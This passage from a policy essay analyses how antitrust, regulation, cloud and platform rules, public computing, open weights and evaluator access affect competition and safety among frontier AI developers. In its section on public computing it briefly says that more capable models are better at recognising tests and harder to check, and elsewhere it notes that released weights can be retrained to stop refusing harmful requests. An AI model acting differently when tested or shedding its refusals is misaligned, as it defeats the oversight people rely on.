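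The accord carries little antitrust risk because it doesn't address the pace of development. Each company promises to control its own models, which it could have done alone, and remains free to release them whenever it wants. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings could create antitrust problems if executives discussed release dates or training plans. Trump's signature would not protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, and ruled that they would have had no immunity even if government officials had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it.

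### Amodei's turn to legislation

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) this time asks Congress for rules that would bind every frontier developer. He still believes that competition can improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, mostly likes this but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want Anthropic to hire them, which could give its rivals a false impression.

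Competition for staff can spread a practice that is easy to adopt, but it is less likely to make a company accept falling behind. Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that the public is in danger if even one company goes back on its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A law would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because developers that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with one another. The government can punish a developer that breaks the law, whereas no court would enforce an illegal pact.

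Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises five rules proposed by Anthropic's CEO. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. The government could also stop a developer from training or using a model whose abilities passed certain limits before its safeguards had caught up.

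Anthropic already applies a waiting period to its own models, but only for 14 days and with an exception for safety research. Choosing 14 days over 90 makes sense if rivals are close behind. Suppose the leader finishes training a model on 1 March and its rival finishes one on 1 May. If only the leader waits 90 days, it can start using its model for research on 30 May, a month after the rival. If it waits 14 days, it can start on 15 March and keep most of its lead. If the law makes both wait 90 days, the leader can start on 30 May and the rival on 30 July, so the leader keeps its full two-month lead.

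Anthropic has also accepted a larger delay on its own. It postponed the main stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. InfoCom reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

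Others think an American law would not go far enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate one. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first.

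Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). But any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a law that limits the pace of development would need many Republican votes.

### Whether safety rules favour large firms

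As the White House's adviser on AI, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Semafor. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Critics can make this charge whenever Anthropic asks for regulation. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios expected new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

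The economic argument behind the charge is that safety rules impose fixed costs, which a large firm can spread over more sales. Suppose a law requires every AI company to assess its models, hire an outside auditor and publish reports, at a cost of $20 million a year, plus 0.1 percent of revenue for handling incidents. A developer with revenue of $30 billion pays $50 million, or 0.17 percent of its revenue. A firm with revenue of $200 million pays $20.2 million, or about 10 percent. If its profit margin was 10 percent before the law, complying takes all of its profit.

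These costs are assumptions, because the AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects well. Europe's privacy law offers an indirect test. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites used. A week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small ones, so concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. The study supports Sacks's general point, but the small suppliers lost business because websites dropped them, not necessarily because they could not afford to comply.

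The argument is weaker for companies that want to train frontier models, because they already face much larger costs. In the earlier example, where each user contributes $20, a developer needs 50 million users to cover its training costs. A $20 million compliance bill raises that to 51 million, so a newcomer that can afford the training can also afford the reports.

A required delay before release can cost a newcomer much more than paperwork. If a newcomer has no product on sale and spends $80 million a month, a three-month delay costs it $240 million, 12 times as much as a year of compliance. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits. Amodei's waiting period would hurt a newcomer less, because it limits the use of a new model for AI research but not its sale.

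### Who the rules should cover

Amodei has answered critics by saying that Anthropic tries to slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", according to Fortune (2026). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with revenue or spending below a certain amount. California's SB 53, for example, requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, according to 404 Media. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same revenue threshold.

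Exempting firms with revenue below $500 million spares the firm in the example with $200 million in revenue from compliance costs, but it can discourage firms near the threshold from growing. At a 10 percent margin, a firm with $490 million in revenue earns $49 million. Just above $500 million, it has to pay about $20.5 million for compliance, and it needs almost $700 million in revenue to earn $49 million again. It may prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger company that already complies. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as a firm grows.

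Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A new developer can train a frontier model with investors' money before it sells anything, while a company with high sales may just build applications on other firms' models. The table compares three imaginary companies under different rules.

| Who must comply | Large developer: $30 billion revenue, $10 billion spent on training | New frontier developer: $50 million revenue, $1 billion spent on training | Application company: $600 million revenue, $5 million spent on training |
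|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training costs above $100 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both revenue and training costs above those amounts | Yes | No | No |

The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers that have high revenue and have also trained a very large model, so they work like the rule in the last row of the table. This protects newcomers, but it also exempts a newcomer that builds a dangerous model before it has many customers. A rule based on training costs alone would cover that developer. The $20 million compliance cost would equal 40 percent of the new developer's revenue but only 2 percent of its training spending.

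Startups dispute that revenue exemptions free them from the burden of compliance, according to Lawfare. For example, a bank that is accountable for its suppliers might demand the same safety documents from a small firm as from a large one. Lawfare recommends looking at companies' actual experience as well as the text of a bill.

Differences between state laws add to the burden. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and Mowshowitz agrees because he wants states to be able to respond to new dangers. But if ten states each required a different report that cost $1 million to prepare, the reports would cost 0.03 percent of revenue for a developer with $30 billion in revenue and 1.7 percent for one with $600 million. A single national standard would be cheaper for the smaller firm, but states could not go further if Congress set it too low.

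A well-chosen threshold still leaves open who writes the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, argues that if only companies with "armies of lawyers" have to deal with the regulator, they will shape its rules and shut out new competitors. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model. Both worries are reasonable, especially about tests, because the largest developers know the most about them and could help design ones that suit their own models.

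The proposed waiting period is harder to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic. Anthropic's own version applies only to new models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that limit, a rival that matched the leader would not have to wait. In the example, the rival could start using its model for research on 1 May, while the leader would have to wait until 30 May.

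## Measures that open the market and what they do to risk

Exempting small firms from safety rules saves them money, but it does not get them chips, customers or access to a leading developer's models. Governments have stronger tools for helping firms get these. The tools encourage different kinds of firms to enter the market, so they affect safety differently.

### Limits on mergers and exclusive deals

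A competition authority can stop one company from buying a supplier that its rivals also need. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry, for $40 billion. The FTC sued to block the purchase in December 2021, and the companies abandoned it two months later. Arm is still independent, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design processors with its technology. Nobody can know how Nvidia would have treated these companies if it had owned Arm.

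An authority can block only deals it has the power to review, and tests based on turnover miss companies such as Hugging Face. Germany and Austria also consider the purchase price. In Germany, a purchase worth more than €400 million can need approval even if the target sells very little, as long as it has substantial operations there. A similar rule for the whole EU could cover a $12.93 billion purchase.

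Blocking too many acquisitions can discourage entry, because startup investors often expect to make their money by selling the company. Suppose a new developer needs $100 million. It has a 10 percent chance of growing into an independent company worth $600 million and a 30 percent chance of being worth $200 million to a larger firm. Investors can expect $120 million back (0.1 × 600 + 0.3 × 200). If the law forbids every sale to a larger firm, they can expect only $60 million and will not invest. If it forbids only sales to the market leaders, and other buyers would pay $150 million, they can expect $105 million, which is just enough to justify investing.

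Exclusive terms are easier to regulate than mergers. A rule could let a cloud provider invest in a developer and sell it computing power, but bar the provider from stopping the developer from using other clouds or demanding its revenue figures and model outputs. OpenAI negotiated out of most of its exclusive terms with Microsoft, so the rule would mainly help developers with less bargaining power. It would reduce the risk that power is abused by keeping existing developers independent, and it would not add another competitor to the race.

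### Separating cloud from model businesses

A stricter rule would make Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between renting out computing power and developing frontier models. In the earlier example, a cloud provider that fully owned a developer gained $700 million a year by cutting off that developer's rival. If the provider didn't own the developer, cutting off the rival would lose it the rival's $300 million.

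The best-known precedent is AT&T, which controlled the local telephone lines that competing long-distance companies needed. The U.S. government sued it in 1974. AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984, and MCI and Sprint then took a large part of the long-distance market. But the remedy took ten years, and the AI market changes much faster than that.

Britain tried a milder version in 2006. BT, the former telephone monopoly, put its local network into a division called Openreach, which had to serve BT's competitors on the same terms as BT. Competitors signed up millions of broadband customers over Openreach's lines within a few years, though cuts in regulated prices also helped. A similar rule in AI would require Google's cloud business to offer outside developers the same chips, prices and waiting times that Google DeepMind gets.

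A full split would reduce safety in some ways. Google DeepMind would lose Alphabet's profits and have to raise money from investors, as Anthropic does. It might no longer be able to pay for the damage from a $20 billion disaster, and it would have no advertising income to fund it while it tested a model for another three months.

On the other hand, a cloud provider with no models of its own and no stakes in developers would have less to lose by cutting off a dangerous customer. The Openreach approach would let Alphabet keep funding Google DeepMind, but the conflict of interest would remain.

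### Equal terms and easier switching in the cloud

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. In June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it considered their cloud services, AWS and Azure, to be gatekeepers (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Neither service meets the law's numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied on their entrenched users, high switching costs and many years in the lead.

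The European Commission found that Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud provider. The two companies also seem to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates. Amazon has about 30 percent of the European cloud market and Microsoft 25 percent, according to Commission figures in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

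If designated as gatekeepers, Microsoft and Amazon would have six months to make their clouds work better with others, reduce customer lock-in and stop favouring their own products, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech*, which expected a decision in November. On 30 November, Reuters reported that the Commission was still preparing its decision and that it would come with further conditions, which Reuters' sources did not describe. Trading Center's *Amazon e Microsoft, Reuters anticipa nuovi vincoli UE per i 2 colossi* stressed that the decision was still only expected and its timing uncertain.

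The Commission is also examining whether the DMA's existing duties can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing, so designation might achieve little until the Commission updates them. According to ITPro, AWS argues that the European market is competitive, that designation could deter investment, and that another EU law, the Data Act, already covers switching between clouds. The Data Act bans charges for switching provider from January 2027.

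The UK has relied on persuasion so far. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, which finished in July 2025, recommended considering AWS and Microsoft for "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on each of them. It found that fees for moving data out discouraged customers from leaving. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the investigation also found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google materially more for important business software than it charged customers who ran the same software on Azure.

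In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted non-binding commitments from both companies, Tech Policy Press reported. The board promised in *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* to review progress after six months. By October, according to the CMA, both companies had removed data transfer fees for customers who change provider and reduced them for customers who use several clouds. They had also begun to connect their data centres with competitors', but the first competitor to benefit was Google, the third-largest cloud provider, rather than a newcomer.

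On 19 November the CMA asked cloud developers for evidence on the systems that control who can log in and on Kubernetes, a tool for running software across many machines, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It will publish another update in spring 2027 and could still open a formal investigation. Mark Boost, who runs the small British cloud provider Civo, told ITPro that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact" (*Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*).

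The CMA has gone further on Microsoft's business software, where it has proposed strategic market status and must decide by February 2027. It would then examine whether other AI tools can compete fairly with Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Microsoft replied that customers can already use Copilot alongside competing services, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*.

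Fees are only part of the cost of leaving a cloud provider. Trading Center gives the example of a company that pays €120,000 a year for cloud services and could get the same services elsewhere for €108,000. If adapting its software and moving cost €30,000, the company would recover the money in 30 months. Better technical and contract terms that cut the cost to €18,000 would shorten that to 18 months.

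These duties mainly help firms that build on existing models and smaller developers that fear foreclosure. Customers who can switch more easily can also punish everyday errors by leaving. But a duty to serve everyone could make cloud providers a weaker check on misuse, unless they may still refuse customers that break safety rules. A provider could also use safety as an excuse to refuse a competitor. A regulator could prevent this by approving the grounds for refusal in advance and applying them to the provider's own model business too. Regulators might also need to tell other providers about a refusal, since easier switching also helps a rejected customer move elsewhere.

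### Access to WhatsApp for rival assistants

In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban companies from WhatsApp's business service if their main product there was an AI assistant. The ban took effect for existing assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity on 15 January 2026. A shop could still use another developer's model to answer its customers, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app, and in Turkey it had an icon users could not remove and a place in the search bar.

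Meta later offered to let competitors back for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was too high for them to stay in business on WhatsApp, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored for AI* (2026). Suppose a competing assistant earns 50 cents a month per user, sends each user 60 replies a month and pays Meta one cent per reply. The fee comes to 60 cents, so the assistant loses money on each user, while Meta AI pays no fee.

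In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. The Commission used ordinary antitrust law rather than the DMA, and acted before reaching a verdict because, as Ribera said, "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted" (The Irish Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*, 2026). Meta could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Turkey's competition authority has issued a similar order.

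Meta is appealing and objects that OpenAI and other very large companies can now use for free a service that many European businesses pay for. The objection is reasonable, and half the companies that complained to the Commission were American AI companies. But smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke also regained access. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access.

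The order only restores the conditions that applied before the ban, so users still have to look for a rival assistant, while Meta AI is built into the app. Even so, the order makes it harder for Meta to decide which assistant hundreds of millions of people use, and it could reduce the lock-in that von Thun expects from personal agents. It does little to speed up the race because it adds no frontier model.

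Misuse is a greater concern, because a dishonest assistant could defraud users or collect their private messages. Meta should therefore be able to require security checks, as long as Meta AI has to pass the same ones.

### Public computing

Governments can also offer computing power themselves. The U.S. National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported hundreds of projects. Researchers and teachers apply to it for computing time. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donate some of that time. California's SB 53 set up a group to design CalCompute, a public cloud for research and smaller firms, but the state still has to fund it. The EU plans up to five AI gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and has proposed a €20 billion fund for them.

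These programmes differ greatly in scale. By the formula used earlier, 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, working at 40 percent of their top speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. One gigafactory could therefore train a very large model, which would take far more compute than a typical NAIRR grant provides.

Supporters often assume that more computing power lets developers do more safety work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show when this is wrong. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts them all:

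performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is. α and β measure how quickly each kind of work improves with more computing. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

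If a lower price leads a developer to buy c times as much computing for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by:

c^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the developer buys four times as much computing. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise from 4 to about 5.7, and the chance rises from 80 to 85 percent. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to about 2.8 and the chance to 74 percent, because the extra danger outweighs the extra safety work. Real developers might also change how they divide their computing. Jensen and colleagues allow for this and still find that, when developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β.

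Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier AI, and it may differ between kinds of safety. For everyday errors it could be low or even negative, because customers do not consider a system good unless it is reliable. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. For loss of control it could be high, since more capable models are better at recognising tests and harder for people to check.

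In this model, subsidising computing for only one developer can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending partly on the size of the subsidy. A very large subsidy makes the race safe, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy to the weaker of two developers brings them closer together, and if higher performance makes safety much harder to achieve, both then take less care over safety. This is an argument against using a gigafactory to help a European developer almost catch up with the leaders.

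Even subsidizing a developer that fears disaster more than its rival does can increase risk, because the rival may cut corners to stay competitive. Under many of the conditions that Jensen and colleagues tried, helping the less careful developer was safer. They found a reliable case for helping the more careful one only when its rival greatly underestimated how hard safety was and only the winner of the race could cause a disaster.

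The model has a fixed set of developers, so it cannot show what happens when public computing brings in a new one. It also assumes the prize is worth the same whenever someone wins it. Jensen and colleagues could not prove their claims mathematically, so they checked them numerically for many combinations of values. Their results are more useful as warnings about how a subsidy could fail than as forecasts.

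A government could try to avoid the problem by reserving its computing for safety work, but a developer could then shift its own safety money to capabilities. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety and receives $50 million of public computing for that purpose. It could cut its own safety budget by $50 million, spend the money on capabilities and still report the same amount of safety work. To prevent this, the government would have to require the developer to maintain its own safety spending and check that it did.

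Universities and independent evaluators have no frontier model whose development would speed up, so giving them computing power is more likely to improve safety. They could use part of a gigafactory for experiments that are now too expensive for them, such as training a large model with and without dangerous material in its training data.

### Open-weight release

Governments can encourage developers to publish their models' parameters by funding open-weight models, buying products built on them or exempting them from some rules. The EU's AI Act exempts many open models, but not the most powerful ones, from some paperwork. In 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department recommended that the government watch for new risks but not restrict open-weight models for now.

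Publishing a model's weights greatly helps firms that build on existing models, since they can run the model on any cloud and keep using it if its developer closes down. It also lets evaluators test the model without permission. It does less to help new companies compete at the frontier, because a company that starts from a published model still needs enough computing power to build a better one. If many firms adopt the same open-weight model, their products will share its faults.

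Misuse is the main drawback of open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can ban a criminal or improve a filter. Once a model's weights are released, however, its developer cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy and some skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Delaying a model's publication helps only if other people can use the time to protect themselves. Suppose defenders have access to a model that finds security flaws, and each month they repair 15 percent of the flaws that remain. After six months, 38 percent of the flaws are left (0.85⁶), and after a year 14 percent. A developer that waited a year to publish the model would give criminals far fewer targets. But defenders have no similar way to repair the weaknesses that a biological weapon exploits, so delaying a model that helps someone make one would achieve much less.

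Publishing models has an uncertain effect on the risk of losing control of AI. In Gan's model the race disappears if every developer publishes all its findings at once, but one developer that publishes a finished AI model mostly helps the others catch up. Published models also make it harder for one company or government to monopolise AI, though a government that wants to spy on its citizens can use them too. Both camps might accept publishing models well behind the frontier after testing them for dangerous abilities, but they are unlikely to agree about publishing the newest ones.

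### Guaranteed access for independent evaluators

Evaluators still mostly need a developer's invitation to test its frontier models. A law could instead give approved evaluators the right to test these models before release and during internal use, and to publish their findings once the developer has had time to fix any problems. It could also protect evaluators from being sued or losing their accounts for this work.

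The EU has tried something similar with social media. Its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A legal right to data may therefore achieve little without penalties.

To keep evaluators from becoming lenient, a public agency could assign them and pay them from a levy, much as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. A levy of 0.1 percent on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised $16.3 million.

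More evaluators also mean more people who could leak a model. If ten evaluators each held a copy, and each copy had a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be almost 10 percent. Evaluators could avoid most of this risk by working on the developer's own computers. Small developers would need protection from long delays, such as a fixed time limit for each test.

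Good evaluators can look for all four kinds of danger, but they cannot find every fault. Their reports also change nothing unless customers, insurers or a regulator act on them.

### Choosing who gets a dangerous model

When tests show that a model can break into important computer systems, keeping it from the public gives defenders time to repair their software. It also gives whoever controls access to the model considerable power over other companies.

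Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos through a programme, Project Glasswing. Its partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. OpenAI let ordinary customers use GPT-6 Astra but limited its most dangerous cyber abilities to a small group it had vetted.

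Anthropic's main criterion, responsibility for software that many people depend on, was sensible because a flaw in Windows or a large cloud service can affect hundreds of millions of people. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so, and a developer that selects its own investors' companies has a conflict of interest even when the choice is justified.

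Companies without access to a restricted model can lose business through no fault of their own. Suppose two security firms each find 300 of the 1,000 flaws in a client's systems. One of them then gets the model and finds 900. Clients will prefer that firm, and many may stay with it after its competitor gets the same model a year later.

Organisations can benefit from a dangerous model without controlling it. The developer could run the model on their software and send them the results. A small maker of hospital software could then repair the flaws the model found without receiving a tool for breaking into other systems. The maker would still need enough staff to make the repairs. One person who can repair five flaws a week would need almost two years to repair 500.

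Fair criteria for access might include the following:

- **Need:** Organisations come first if many people would suffer from an attack on their systems, whether or not they are good customers.
- **Security:** Each recipient can protect its access, keeps records of what it does with the model, and tests only systems that it owns or has permission to test.
- **Equal treatment:** Competitors that meet the same standard get access at the same time and price, and investors get no preference.
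- **Review:** The developer publishes its criteria, gives reasons for a refusal and allows an appeal to somebody independent.
- **Expiry:** The restriction ends on a fixed date unless an independent body finds that it is still needed.

The last condition matters because competitors may build a similar model within months. Once criminals can get one elsewhere, restricting access to the original protects few people but still favours those with access.

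A government agency could choose the recipients instead, and would know more about national security. But it could also reward allies and punish critics, a serious concern after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An independent panel that includes technical experts, small firms and public services would be harder to capture, but officials might still need to give it secret information about threats.

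Rules on outside access also don't cover the developer, which always has the model first and can use it for its own research. Evaluators should therefore examine internal use too, and Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit that use.

### The measures compared

Both camps could accept a measure that gives customers more choice, or lets outsiders scrutinise developers more closely, without adding another developer to the race or giving more people access to dangerous abilities. The table applies that test to each measure. "Lower" and "higher" refer to the likely effect on risk, and all the entries are judgements rather than measurements.

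| Measure | Helps new frontier developers? | Helps firms that build on models? | Helps evaluators? | Everyday errors | Misuse | Loss of control | Abuse of power | Could both camps accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on mergers and exclusive deals | A little | Yes | No | Lower | Little effect | Unclear | Lower | Yes, for exclusive terms |
| Separating cloud from models | A little | Yes | No | Unclear | Mixed | Mixed | Lower | Unlikely |
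| Equal cloud terms and easier switching | A little | Yes | A little | Lower | Mixed | Little effect | Lower | Yes, if providers can refuse dangerous customers |
| Access to platforms such as WhatsApp | A little | Yes | No | Lower | Mixed | Little effect | Lower | Yes, with the same security rules for all |
| Public computing for research and testing | No | A little | Yes | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower | Yes |
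| Public computing for a new frontier developer | Yes | A little | No | Lower | Higher | Higher | Mixed | No |
| Open-weight release at the frontier | A little | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Higher | Unclear | Mixed | No |
| Open-weight release after a delay and tests | Very little | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Slightly higher | Little effect | Lower | Possibly |
| Guaranteed access for evaluators | No | No | Yes | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower | Yes |
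| Restricted release with fair criteria | No | A little | A little | Little effect | Lower | Little effect | Mixed | Yes |
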